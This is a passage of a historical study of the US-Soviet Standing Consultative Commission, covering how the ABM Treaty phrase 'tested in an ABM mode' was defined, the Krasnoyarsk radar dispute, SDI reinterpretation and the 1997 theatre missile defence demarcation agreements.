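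The list of events does not clearly cover the activity that started the dispute. The SA-5 radar had apparently tracked strategic missiles, but the State Department's account does not mention it guiding an ABM interceptor or working with an ABM radar. Under the American list of 1972, measurements during re-entry would have counted as testing in an ABM mode. The Americans gave up that criterion in 1978, but they got a separate rule in the section on air defence radars, which bars both countries from measuring strategic missiles with such radars when using them as instrumentation at test ranges. This let the two governments stop the conduct without deciding whether it had been testing in an ABM mode, and without the Soviets having to admit a past breach.

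The parties also promised not to test air defence and ABM components at the same time at the same test range. The treaty's text did not require this, so the promise was closer to a practical arrangement than to an interpretation.

The section on test ranges made a bigger change to the meaning of a treaty term, and is probably the part of the statement closest to an amendment. In 1972 the Americans had read "additionally agreed test ranges" to mean that the governments had to agree before either put ABM equipment at a new range. Under the 1978 statement, a country could start building a range and notify the other within 30 days of the start of construction, not counting excavation. Once the country had answered any questions, the range would count as "additionally agreed". "Agreed" now meant something close to "notified", though the range still had to be consistent with the treaty's aims.

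### What the commissioners added aloud

After the initialling, each commissioner made a formal statement. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) and *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (Ustinov, 1978) use exactly the same words, and both men described them as part of the general understanding. The statements put both sides on record with the same reading, whereas in 1972 only the Americans had recorded theirs.

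The statements contain the only numerical threshold in the 1978 package, which concerns where a country may put phased-array instrumentation radars. Phased-array radars steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once.

| Instrumentation radar | Where it may stand |
|---|---|
| Phased-array, potential above three million | ABM test ranges only |
| Phased-array, potential of three million or less, measures strategic missiles in flight | ABM test ranges, or places at which strategic missiles are aimed in tests |
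| Phased-array, potential of three million or less, does not measure strategic missiles in flight | Anywhere consistent with the treaty |
| Not phased-array | Anywhere consistent with the treaty |

"Potential" is still power in watts times antenna area in square metres, as in 1972. A radar that emits an average of 30,000 watts from a 100-square-metre antenna is exactly at the threshold. The negotiators took the threshold from the smaller of the two large ABM radars that the treaty allowed at a site defending missile silos. The State Department's 1979 report misprints the unit of antenna area as square miles. A square mile is about 2.6 million square metres, so a limit in those units would have been far beyond any radar of the time.

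The commissioners also explained that a radar is not tracking a missile just because the missile passes through its field of view. That protected the many military radars that might detect a missile by accident. If the parties disagreed about whether a particular radar was an ABM radar, that question would also go to the SCC.

### The 1985 addition

The promise not to test air defence and ABM components at the same time soon needed clarifying. The 1978 text also allowed air defence radars at a range to keep protecting it, independently of any tests there. A country that ran its air defence radars during an ABM test could therefore say it was only guarding the range, and the two sides were again arguing about purpose.

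The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding*, signed on 6 June 1985, replaced "testing" with "operation" for this purpose. It barred both countries from launching a strategic missile towards an ABM test range, or an ABM interceptor from one, while air defence components there were operating for any reason. The other side's sensors had at least some chance of detecting both a launch and a working radar.

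The one exception was that a country could use its air defences if a hostile or unidentified aircraft appeared unexpectedly during a launch. It then had to notify the other side as soon as possible, within 30 days at most, and describe what had happened. Any further information was voluntary, and the two sides could consult in the SCC if necessary. The weakness of this exception was that the country reporting the aircraft might be the only one that had seen it. But a country that kept reporting such aircraft during its ABM tests would look suspicious, and its own notifications would be a record of the incidents.

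### Three invented cases

None of the following cases happened, but they show how far the texts go.

Suppose a country fires an ABM interceptor at a target missile. An ABM radar guides the interceptor, while an air defence radar nearby tracks the target and sends its data to the ABM radar. Under paragraph 4, the air defence radar has been tested in an ABM mode, because it tracked a strategic missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that was guiding an interceptor. The country can't call it an instrumentation radar, since it was built for air defence. Every radar of the same type now counts as an ABM radar, and the country has also broken its promises about measurements and simultaneous testing.

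Suppose a coastal radar with no connection to any ABM equipment is watching aircraft when a test missile crosses its field of view. Under the texts, this is clearly not testing in an ABM mode. But if the operators turn their attention to the missile and follow it for five minutes, the protection for missiles that merely pass through no longer applies, and none of the events in paragraph 4 has occurred either. The commissioners would have to discuss the case, and they would probably start with the radar's purpose and what the operators did with the data.

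In the third, harder case, a country tests a new air defence missile, guided by its own air defence radar, against a target that flies like a strategic missile. No known ABM component takes part, so the list in paragraph 4 does not literally apply. The test still looks very much like an attempt to learn whether the missile can stop strategic missiles, and the other country could object under Article VI whatever the phrase means. The owner might reply that the system is meant for shorter-range missiles, which the treaty did not limit. The 1978 statement does not distinguish between the two kinds of missile defence, a problem that the Standing Consultative Commission (1997) later approached partly through interceptor speed. This gap is serious because Article VI was meant to stop countries from upgrading air defences in this way.

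### The case for leaving it vague

Graybeal used this same phrase as an example in 1979, when he argued to the senators that a rival can design around numerical limits and that general language leaves more room to challenge the rival. In the same testimony he called clear, mutually agreed definitions essential. He had left the commission in 1976 and was speaking for himself.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Graybeal wanted the parties to agree on what they were limiting but was wary of fixing the exact point at which a limit began. The 1978 text mostly follows that advice. It defines "tested in an ABM mode" by events, such as guiding an interceptor, and sets no minimum height, speed or range for a test. The three million figure determines only where certain radars may be placed.

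His worry about numbers seems right but incomplete. A country could build a phased-array instrumentation radar with a potential of 2.9 million and, if the radar did not measure strategic missiles, put it almost anywhere. But a country can also design around a list of events, for example by running a test with no recognised ABM component present, as in the third invented case. Any precise rule, with or without a number, leaves some conduct just outside it. The purpose test and the reference to Article VI were useful because they gave the other side a basis for arguing about such conduct.

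The SA-5 case gives some support to the argument for vagueness. The Americans complained without an agreed definition, and the activity stopped. But they already had a fairly specific criterion of their own, and a loosely worded exemption weakened their complaint. Vague language also allows both sides to make challenges. The Soviets had questioned American radars too, and the United States had good reason to want written exclusions for those radars.

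Agreed wording also lets people check accusations against it. The Heritage Foundation paper alleged that the Soviets had repeatedly tested air defence missiles "in a discernable ABM mode" above 100,000 feet (about 30 kilometres). Height was one of the American criteria in 1972, but it is not in the 1978 definition, so a high-altitude test would not by itself have met the agreed standard. Such a test might still have been evidence of a capability forbidden by Article VI. By 1990 the first Bush administration acknowledged that it knew of no violations of the 1978 definition.

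On balance, the definition was worth having. It settled the common questions about radars and remained vague mostly where the parties could not yet describe the technology or would have wanted to look at the facts of a particular test.

### How the texts took effect, and when the public saw them

The 1978 statement was not ratified. The two commissioners declared that their governments would use it from the day it was initialled. The 1985 understanding likewise applied from the day it was signed. The United States could skip ratification because it treated the texts as ways of carrying out the treaty. Graybeal had given the same reason for not asking the Senate to approve the 1974 dismantling procedures, which he said set no new limits.

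That reason fits the definition of the phrase quite well but the rest of the package less well. The ban on simultaneous testing and the rule confining some smaller radars to places where missiles land were additional restraints, and a strict senator might have asked to vote on them. But they were narrow, applied equally to both countries, and supported a ban that the Senate had already approved.

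Most senators would have had trouble raising the point in public, because the text was secret. Six congressional committees usually received a record of the commission's understandings. But when Buchheim gave the Foreign Relations Committee an unclassified summary of the SCC's work in 1979, he listed the dismantling procedures and several later documents but left out the definition he had initialled ten months earlier. The State Department's report mentioned the agreement on test ranges but not the one defining "tested in an ABM mode".

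The government was only slightly more open in 1985. It announced that the two countries had signed an understanding related to the ABM Treaty, and an unnamed official said that they had "clarified" some terminology but would "break no new ground", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. This undersold the document, which restricted when each country could launch missiles at its own test ranges. By 1990 American arms control specialists were describing the 1978 definition in print. Exactly when the full text became public is unclear, but for at least its first year, and probably much longer, outsiders argued about Soviet "ABM mode" tests without being able to read the agreed definition.

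## Disputes the commission did not settle in the 1980s

The June 1985 understanding on air defence radars was an exception for its time. During Reagan's first term, the United States accused the Soviet Union of a growing number of violations, and the SCC settled almost none of the resulting disputes. Some charges concerned the unratified SALT II, which both governments by then observed only as a political commitment, but the most serious concerned the ABM Treaty, which was in force.

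### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983, American analysts found a large phased-array radar under construction at Abalakovo, near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The CIA estimated in a report that work had begun at least two years earlier, and judged that the radar was meant to give early warning of missile attack.

Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed new early warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The rule was meant to give the other side time to respond, because large radars take years to build and the negotiators expected them to be the first visible sign that a country was preparing a nationwide missile defence. A radar on the border can detect an incoming attack but is badly placed to direct interceptors over the interior. The Soviet radar at Abalakovo was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east across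 some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory.

When the Americans complained in the SCC that September, the Soviets answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The treaty would have allowed such a radar, but the claim was false. Agreed Statement F, which accompanied the treaty, restricted phased-array radars with a potential above three million but exempted those used for space tracking or as national technical means, regardless of location. As with the SA-5, legality depended on the radar's purpose, and early warning radars can also do some space tracking.

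The Americans based their case on the radar's design. As Everard summarises it in *Arms Control Discourse*, a thesis sympathetic to the commission, the radar closely resembled known Soviet early warning radars, its frequency was too low for good space tracking, and its antenna pointed at the horizon and away from most satellite orbits.

By the spring of 1985 the Soviets had added the legal argument that nobody could find a violation before the radar was working. They called stopping construction "out of the question". The exchange appears in the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), a partly declassified paper setting out American agencies' positions for the commission's 29th session. Everard accepts a version of the Soviet argument because the treaty never defines "deploy", and he regards the unfinished radar as only a potential violation. The wording may allow this, but if a radar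 counted only once it was switched on, the other side would lose the years of warning that the rule was supposed to provide.

Soviet officials knew that the space-tracking story was weak. Vitaly Katayev (1986), who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, conceded in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced inward. According to Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, the CIA had already concluded in a June 1986 report that the radar would close a gap in early warning coverage, and that the Soviets had put it in the wrong place to save money and stay near transport. Everard cites a former Soviet general's estimate that a site on the permafrost farther north would have cost about a billion roubles, compared with 350 million inland.

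Pentagon officials saw a more threatening purpose in the radar. The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) quoted Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary, who called such radars the foundation of any territorial defense. It now looks more likely that the Soviets chose the site to save money, but the radar broke the siting rule either way.

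### How the radar came down

Work on the radar continued after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In September 1987 his government let three members of Congress tour the site, where their party took more than a thousand photographs. The next month Gorbachev offered to stop construction for a year. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, replied that only dismantling the radar would be enough.

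Four weeks later, senior Soviet officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, discussed what they might get in return for concessions on the radar. Their memo, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), proposed mothballing it if the Americans did the same with new radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. As a last resort, the Soviets could dismantle the Soviet radar's equipment if both countries agreed to stay in the treaty for ten years. The officials advised keeping the other American accusations off the summit agenda and leaving them to the SCC.

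The complaint about Thule and Fylingdales was partly a bargaining chip, but it also raised a genuine question of interpretation, on which the commission made no progress. The United States was replacing old radars at the two sites, both outside its own territory, with phased arrays. The Americans called this modernisation of existing sites, while the Soviets called it deployment of new radars where Article VI did not allow them. Everard thinks that if the SCC was ineffective at all, it was over these two radars, because the Soviets eventually gave way on theirs and the Americans did not.

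In 1988 the Americans increased the pressure. In July, Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, sent him a staff paper with a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. The paper discussed declaring the radar a "material breach", which in international law is a violation serious enough to let the other party suspend some or all of the treaty. Both options in the paper included announcing that there would be no START treaty until the Soviets resolved the violation.

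At the ABM Treaty review in Geneva that August, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov admitted over lunch that the radar was in the wrong place. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the review says he tried to save it by suggesting baffles to restrict its beam, and later a space-tracking station run by both countries. His American counterpart, William Burns, rejected anything short of destroying the radar. Karpov told him that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it. The following month the Soviets were still promoting an international space science centre at the site, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1988).

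Shevardnadze told the Americans in September 1989 that his government would dismantle the station completely. On 23 October he told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989). He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed the memo on trading the radar two years earlier.

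The SCC gave the Americans a place to make the complaint, but ministers and their advisers did the bargaining that resolved it. The change of leadership in Moscow was probably necessary, because Gorbachev was willing to admit foreign visitors and override people who wanted to keep the radar. But it was not enough by itself. More than four years passed between his taking power and the decision to dismantle the radar, and for much of that time his government sought something in return. The American refusal to accept anything short of dismantling, and the threat to START, seem to have mattered a great deal. Shevardnadze told parliament that dismantling the radar would open the way to a strategic arms agreement.

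In their statement after the 1988 review, reproduced by FAS (1988), the Soviets proposed that the two sides agree on features that distinguish ABM radars from others, and tell each other in advance about plans for large radars and their purposes. Rules like these might have prevented the dispute if the SCC had written them ten years earlier, but by 1988 they could do little about a radar that was already there.

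### Encrypted test signals

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel use to its engineers. The other side can intercept this data, which is called telemetry. During the SALT II years, American analysts relied on Soviet telemetry to estimate the size and payload of new missiles.

Under a common understanding attached to Article XV of SALT II, each country could transmit test data however it liked, including in code, but could not deliberately deny information when the denial "impedes verification" of the treaty. This rule was a problem because only the country doing the verifying knew what information it needed.

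The Americans accused the Soviets of breaking this rule by encrypting too much, and asked them to stop. The Soviets asked which channels the Americans needed to read, but the decision paper records that the United States had been unwilling to tell them. Suppose a missile transmitted on fifty channels and the Americans needed six of them to work out its payload. Naming the six would show the Soviets how American analysts made their estimates, and the Soviets could then design future tests to defeat those methods. But until the Americans named them, the Soviets could say that they were willing to comply and were still waiting for an answer.

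The Americans also asked the Soviets to return to their practices of June 1979, when the two countries signed SALT II. This was sensible because the two sides could compare past and present Soviet conduct instead of arguing about what the Americans needed, and the Americans did not have to name any channels. But the treaty did not require the Soviets to keep their 1979 practices, and they did not agree to do so.

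Encryption worsened another dispute, over whether the Soviet SS-25 missile was a new type. SALT II allowed each country one new type of light ICBM. The Soviets used their allowance on the SS-24 and described the SS-25 as a modernised version of the old SS-13. The treaty's definition of a new type was unusually precise. A missile counted as new if, among other things, its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed from the old one's by more than five percent.

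The Americans estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was about 90 percent greater than the older missile's. The Soviets replied that the Americans had counted a package of test instruments on the new missile but left out a guidance device and equipment for getting past missile defences on the old one. Everard reports that a Stanford research group found a reasonable case on each side, and that even Shultz conceded on television that a lawyer might find the SS-25 technically within the treaty. The five percent limit did not help much when the two sides disagreed about which parts to count. Readable telemetry might have narrowed the gap, as might figures for the disputed parts, which the Soviets did not provide.

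### What the United States chose to raise

The decision paper also shows that much of the argument went on inside the American government. In a covering note, the head of the CIA's arms control staff wrote that the executive branch was "once again highly fractured" over its plans for the SCC, and had been for several years.

All the agencies wanted to press the issues of the Krasnoyarsk radar, encryption and the SS-25, mostly by repeating what they had said in the spring. On Krasnoyarsk, the American delegation would cite the president's finding of a violation, demand dismantling and "avoid detailed technical discussions". On the SS-25, it would declare the violation irreversible, reserve the right to respond and say nothing more. The agencies were divided on whether to raise seven other subjects.

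| Subject | In favour of raising it | Against | A reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw-weight of a submarine missile | Defense Secretary's office | State, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency, CIA director, commissioner | It could expose intelligence sources |
| Suspected SS-16 missiles at Plesetsk | Defense Secretary's office | State, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency, commissioner | Analysts were still assessing new intelligence |
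| Biological weapons | Defense Secretary's office, Joint Chiefs | State, arms control agency, commissioner | The subject was outside the SCC's mandate |
| When a mobile missile counts | State, commissioner | Defense Secretary's office, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency | It belonged in the new arms talks |
| Backfire bomber | Defense Secretary's office | State, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency, commissioner | The evidence had weakened |
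| Rapid reloading of ABM launchers | Defense Secretary's office, Joint Chiefs | State, arms control agency, commissioner | The activity had not recurred |
| Mobile missiles at old SS-7 sites | State, Defense Secretary's office, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency | Commissioner | It might reveal American uncertainty |

The Defense Secretary's office wanted to raise six of the seven, while the commissioner, General Richard Ellis, wanted to raise only one. Ellis was more interested in negotiating. The Soviets had offered to adopt an extra procedure that the two sides had drafted in 1979 for dismantling missile submarines. Ellis wanted to answer with a broader proposal for agreed procedures and an agreed count of weapons. The State Department saw a chance to get rules for heavy bombers, which might settle whether the Soviets had turned some old Bison bombers into tankers.

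The Defense Secretary's office and the Joint Chiefs strongly opposed this. They argued that the new procedure would help the Soviets convert old missile submarines to carry cruise missiles, and that finishing SALT II's paperwork would look like accepting Soviet violations. The first objection had some merit, although the State Department pointed out that the Soviets could already convert submarines under the existing procedure.

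Article V banned ABM launchers that crews could reload rapidly, but it did not define "rapidly". In the spring, the Americans told the Soviets that in 1983 they had seen launchers reloaded in a fairly short time. The Soviet commissioner replied that "a fairly short time" could mean an hour, a day or a full year. He also recalled that in 1975 an American negotiator, speaking of ICBM launchers, had taken rapid reload to mean minutes or perhaps an hour or two, and certainly not days.

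This was almost a chance to agree on a definition, and the Defense Secretary's office wanted to explore what the Soviets understood by the term. The State Department and the arms control agency objected that discussing "rapid" might do harm because, thirteen years after signing the treaty, the US government had still not agreed on what the word meant.

### Defences based on "other physical principles"

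Agreed Statement D of the ABM Treaty also committed the parties to discussions in the SCC about limiting defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers that could replace interceptor missiles. The parties would agree on any limits through the treaty's amendment procedure. The statement did not specify which rules applied until they had agreed.

This became urgent after March 1983, when Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme that included work on space weapons. Article V banned developing or testing space-based ABM systems. Whether the ban covered a laser depended on Article II, which defined an ABM system as one to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

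On the narrow reading, "currently" introduced a list of examples from 1972, and the treaty covered any technology that did the same job, so nobody could test an ABM laser in space. On this reading, Agreed Statement D applied to new kinds of fixed, land-based defences, which a country could develop but could deploy only after an amendment.

The broad reading treated the three components as the definition. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (April 1985) argued for this reading on the grounds that the parties would not have needed a separate statement about future technologies if Article V already covered them. It also argued that the statement refers to systems being "created", which must involve developing and testing them. And in 1972 the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, had told a senator who asked about lasers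 that development work "is not prohibited".

These arguments are respectable but not very strong. Agreed Statement D is not redundant under the narrow reading. Smith's answer fits both readings, because both allowed work on fixed, land-based lasers. The statement also begins with its purpose, which is to ensure that the parties fulfil their obligation not to deploy ABM systems beyond those the treaty permits. It would be strange to introduce a large exemption that way. The Heritage paper even suggested that countries might deploy new systems subject only to later discussion, though it acknowledged that Smith disagreed.

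On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the US national security adviser, said on television that the ABM Treaty allowed the development and testing of missile defences based on new physical principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, supplied the legal argument for this broad reading. A week later Secretary of State George Shultz called it fully justified but said that the Strategic Defense Initiative would stay within the narrow reading for the time being. The Soviets rejected the broad reading.

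The SCC was due to meet on 9 October, three days after McFarlane's announcement. The decision paper for that session contained no plan to discuss new technologies with the Soviets, and mentioned the Strategic Defense Initiative only as a Soviet complaint that the delegation might have to answer. The administration had therefore reinterpreted the treaty without going through the SCC, the body that Agreed Statement D named for discussing new defences. In international law, the new interpretation was only another unilateral statement, like those of 1972.

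The broad reading would also have loosened the treaty's limits on both countries, and Everard notes that some Soviet activity the Americans found suspicious might have been lawful under that reading.

### The Senate's condition of 1988

Many senators worried more about their own role than about lasers. The Senate had approved the treaty in 1972 after officials explained what it meant, and a later president now said it meant something else. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the records and concluded in 1987 that the Senate had approved the narrow reading.

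The Senate responded in May 1988 by attaching a condition to its approval of the INF Treaty. The condition required the United States to interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it at the time of approval, based on the text and on what the administration's representatives had authoritatively told the Senate. A president could adopt a different interpretation only with the Senate's consent to a further treaty or protocol, or through a new law. Reagan ratified the treaty but objected that the condition could not change the constitutional powers of his office. In 1993 the Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty.

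The condition was a response to a unilateral reinterpretation, but its wording also covers interpretations that an American commissioner and the other side agree on. If officials had told senators in 1988 that a term meant one thing, a joint commission could not simply agree that it meant another. Where the president and the Senate had reached no shared understanding, the condition left the question to ordinary American law, which gave a commission more room. This gives an administration that wants flexibility later a slightly perverse incentive to say as little as possible about a vague term during ratification, and it gives senators a reason to ask for details. Senators later also demanded a vote on some of the commission's own texts.

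### Did the commission fail, or did governments abandon it?

Critics argued that a state breaking a treaty gained from private talks because it could keep building while the other side asked questions. The longer this went on, the more belated any response looked. The SCC could not order inspections or impose penalties, and its secrecy spared the offender public pressure. The General Advisory Committee, a panel attached to the US arms control agency, made this argument in a 1983 report to Reagan. According to Time's *A report on arms infractions*, the panel accused the Soviets of "material breaches" of half of the 26 agreements they had joined. It blamed a "near total reliance on secret diplomacy" for the failure to correct them. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, called the SCC process "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept".

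That quotation comes from *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record* by Halsted, an opponent who had run public affairs at the arms control agency until 1981. Halsted argued that the commission had resolved all fourteen complaints of the 1970s, and that progress stopped because officials who wanted to get rid of SALT had no interest in finding out whether the Soviets were complying. He claimed that Weinberger had ordered Ellis to use the SCC only for accusations.

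Everard adds that the new administration postponed the first session of 1981 while it argued about whether to keep using the commission, and that the administration's public charges made private bargaining harder. He notes that nine of the advisory panel's twelve members sat on the board of the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that had campaigned against SALT II. He also quotes a less partisan explanation from the former commissioner Graybeal and the analyst Michael Krepon, who said the commissioner was not free to suggest a proposal when American agencies could not agree on one.

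The Krasnoyarsk radar is the critics' best case. The Soviets told the commission it was for space tracking, which their own staff did not believe, and more patient questioning would probably have achieved nothing. But a tougher forum might not have helped much either, because there were few measures the United States wanted to take. When the White House considered declaring a material breach in 1988, no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty in response.

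The critics are less convincing about some smaller charges, which are not examples of violations continuing while diplomats talked. Brezhnev had promised to build no more than 30 Backfire bombers a year, and by 1985 American intelligence estimated production at about 28 a year, though it still believed the rate had been higher earlier. The Americans had not seen the rapid reloading again. After the 1985 understanding on air defence radars, they saw no further cases of the conduct it restricted, although they still saw related activity that it did not cover. There is good reason to credit the SCC only in the radar case.

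The rapid reload discussion and the Soviet offer on submarines support the defenders. In both cases the Soviets had given the Americans something to work with, but divisions in Washington prevented progress. Halsted still overstates his case. The SCC had not really resolved the SS-19 dispute, and the 1985 instructions were not purely accusatory. For the disputed Bison bombers, every agency approved practical questions about how many aircraft the Soviets had converted, how they had converted them and how to tell a tanker from a bomber. The instructions on Krasnoyarsk fit his description much better, though by then the Americans had reason to think further technical discussion was pointless.

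The encryption dispute does not fit either account well. Both governments kept discussing it, and even a commissioner with complete freedom would have had to choose between exposing American methods and leaving the accusation unproved. The clause was mainly at fault, because it made a violation depend on harm that the injured side could not safely describe.

Graybeal and Krepon (1988) wrote in *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* that unresolved compliance problems contributed to Reagan's decision in May 1986 to stop observing the SALT limits on offensive weapons. After that, the Americans had much less reason to settle with the Soviets what "impedes verification" meant.

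## The 1997 missile defence agreements and the limits of interpretation

The Senate wrote its 1988 condition for the INF Treaty, but in the 1990s senators demanded similar control over agreements the SCC reached under the ABM Treaty. The dispute began with another undefined term, "strategic ballistic missiles". Article VI banned giving other equipment the ability to counter them, but the treaty did not specify which missiles were strategic.

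### Which missiles were strategic

This mattered little in 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), the negotiators had in mind the missiles that the Interim Agreement covered. Land-based missiles counted if they could fly 5,500 kilometres, the distance from the north-eastern edge of the continental United States to the north-western edge of the Soviet Union. No minimum range applied to submarine missiles, because submarines could sail closer to their targets. The Soviet SS-N-5 counted as strategic although it could fly only 1,400 kilometres.

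During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot air defences had limited success against them. The United States was already developing better theatre missile defences, which protect against short- and medium-range missiles. It wanted these defences to work against missiles like China's CSS-2, which had a range of 3,500 kilometres and a top speed of about 5 kilometres per second (km/s). Modern strategic missiles reached at least 7 km/s.

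If a missile counted as "strategic" once its range reached 1,400 kilometres, the ABM Treaty restricted any defence against the CSS-2, even one with little ability to stop a modern strategic missile. But that figure came from an old type of submarine-launched missile that both countries had since retired.

The 1978 definition of "tested in an ABM mode" was not much help, because it dealt mainly with tests involving known ABM equipment. In their own reviews, American officials also used a rule of thumb called the "Foster box", after a Pentagon research director who had testified to the Senate in 1972. They checked a test more closely against the 1978 criteria if the target flew faster than 2 km/s or the interception took place above 40 km. A defence against the CSS-2 would fall well outside these limits.

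### Four years of negotiation

In October 1991, Gorbachev offered to discuss non-nuclear missile defences and joint early warning systems, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000). The first Bush administration held talks on cooperation in 1991 and 1992. The Clinton administration ended those talks and instead, in late 1993, sought agreement in the SCC on a line between ABM systems and theatre defences, a task that diplomats called demarcation.

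The United States proposed counting an interceptor as an ABM interceptor only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 km/s. Russia wanted to lower that threshold to 3 km/s and also cap the interceptor's own speed at 3 km/s. It objected to the word "demonstrated" as well, because a system might be able to stop Russian strategic missiles without having been tested against one.

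The proposed speed cap would have allowed the US Army's new Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) system, whose interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 km/s. But it would have ruled out the Navy's options for defending wide areas from ships, because those options needed interceptor speeds of 4 km/s or more. In 1994 the Americans offered to accept the cap for land-based interceptors and some sea-based ones if they could test faster types up to six times a year. The two sides still could not agree.

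Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995 and called on Clinton to suspend the talks. The SCC postponed its demarcation discussions for half a year, and the Americans went back to proposing a limit on only the target's speed. In June they suggested using an interceptor speed of 3 km/s as a dividing line instead of a cap. Slower interceptors would be exempt if they stayed within the target limits, and each government would judge its own faster ones. By November the two countries had agreed on the slower interceptors, but they continued to disagree about the faster ones through 1996.

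Clinton and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, broke the deadlock in Helsinki in March 1997. The Americans accepted a ban on space-based interceptors for theatre defence, and Russia gave up its cap on interceptor speed. The presidents told their experts to finish quickly, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997). The SCC completed the texts on 21 August, according to its statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997). It had failed to settle the question of speed in more than three years, but took only five months to turn the presidents' bargain into treaty language.

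### What the two statements allowed

The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the agreements in New York on 26 September 1997. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) covered slower interceptors, and its *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) covered faster ones.

| | First Agreed Statement | Second Agreed Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor's speed | 3 km/s or less | Above 3 km/s |
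| Target's maximum speed in tests | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Target's maximum range in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Effect of staying within the target limits | System automatically complies with Article VI(a) | Each country still judges its own system |
| Space-based interceptors | Outside the exemption | Banned |

The target had to stay within limits on both speed and range. A missile that flies 3,500 kilometres by the most efficient path reaches roughly 5 km/s, so the two limits nearly coincide for ordinary flights. The speed limit also covered targets fired very steeply, which could move as fast as a strategic missile but land nearby.

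The parties used attached "common understandings" to close some other gaps. A missile tested even once against a ballistic target counted as an interceptor in all its launches, so a country could not fly it faster in another launch and classify that launch as something else. The parties also agreed to measure speeds relative to the Earth and to treat every space-based interceptor as faster than 3 km/s.

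THAAD shows how the first statement would have worked. Suppose the Army tested THAAD's 2.8 km/s interceptor against a target with a top speed of 4.8 km/s and a range of 3,000 kilometres. All three figures are within the limits, so THAAD would have complied with Article VI(a) even if Russian engineers calculated that it could sometimes hit a strategic missile. If the target had reached 5.2 km/s, THAAD would no longer have complied automatically, and the Americans would have had to defend the test under Article VI and the 1978 definition.

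The Navy Theater Wide system, whose interceptor was expected to fly at just under 4.5 km/s, came under the second statement. The Navy could have used the same 4.8 km/s target, but even after a test within the limits, the United States would still have had to decide whether the system complied with Article VI. It had already certified that it did. Using a 5.2 km/s target would have directly breached the second statement, because the target limits there were an obligation and not just a condition for an exemption.

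The second statement also required the parties to discuss in the SCC any concerns about faster systems. The Clinton administration insisted that this gave Russia no veto. Some Russian observers thought the two countries would have to agree that a system complied before the United States could deploy it. The administration's reading fits the text better, since the parties promised only to "hold consultations and discuss". But the disagreement shows that the statement left the hardest question, when a faster interceptor becomes an ABM interceptor, about as unsettled as it had been in 1993.

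A separate agreement on confidence-building measures was supposed to make this more tolerable. It applied at first to THAAD, Navy Theater Wide and the SA-12, an air defence system that Russia, Belarus and Ukraine had. According to the State Department fact sheets in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Agreements on ABM & START Treaties* (1997), the parties would exchange data on these systems every year and give ten days' notice of test launches against ballistic targets. The data included each interceptor's dimensions and highest demonstrated speed, and the power of the radars. A country could also invite the others to watch a test.

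Russia had wanted to ban some further activities outright, and the negotiators covered several of these with yearly declarations instead. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *Joint Statement on the Annual Exchange of Information* (1997), each party would declare whether it planned to develop interceptors faster than 5.5 km/s on land or in the air, or 4.5 km/s at sea, and whether it planned tests against targets with multiple independent warheads. In 1997 all five declared that they had no such plans. Any party could later change its plans, but the others could then question it in the Commission. Some American critics feared that officials would drop a promising programme to avoid being questioned, and that possibility may have been part of the appeal for Russia.

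Some arms control supporters thought the agreements allowed too much, because an interceptor that works against a target at 5 km/s still has some ability against one at 7 km/s. They also disliked a principle in the second statement's preamble, under which theatre defences must not pose a "realistic threat" to another party's strategic nuclear force. They thought Article VI was stricter, because it barred giving even one non-ABM interceptor the ability to stop one strategic missile. The new principle let the parties ask instead whether a whole defence could stop enough missiles to matter.

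### Clarification or amendment?

The Senate had not voted on the SCC's earlier agreed texts. The commission's 1976 protocol on replacing ABM equipment, for example, took effect on 28 October that year, and the executive branch sent it to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations two months later. In 1993 the Clinton administration expected to handle demarcation in much the same way. It argued it was only clarifying the treaty, which had never been meant to limit theatre defences but did not define where they ended.

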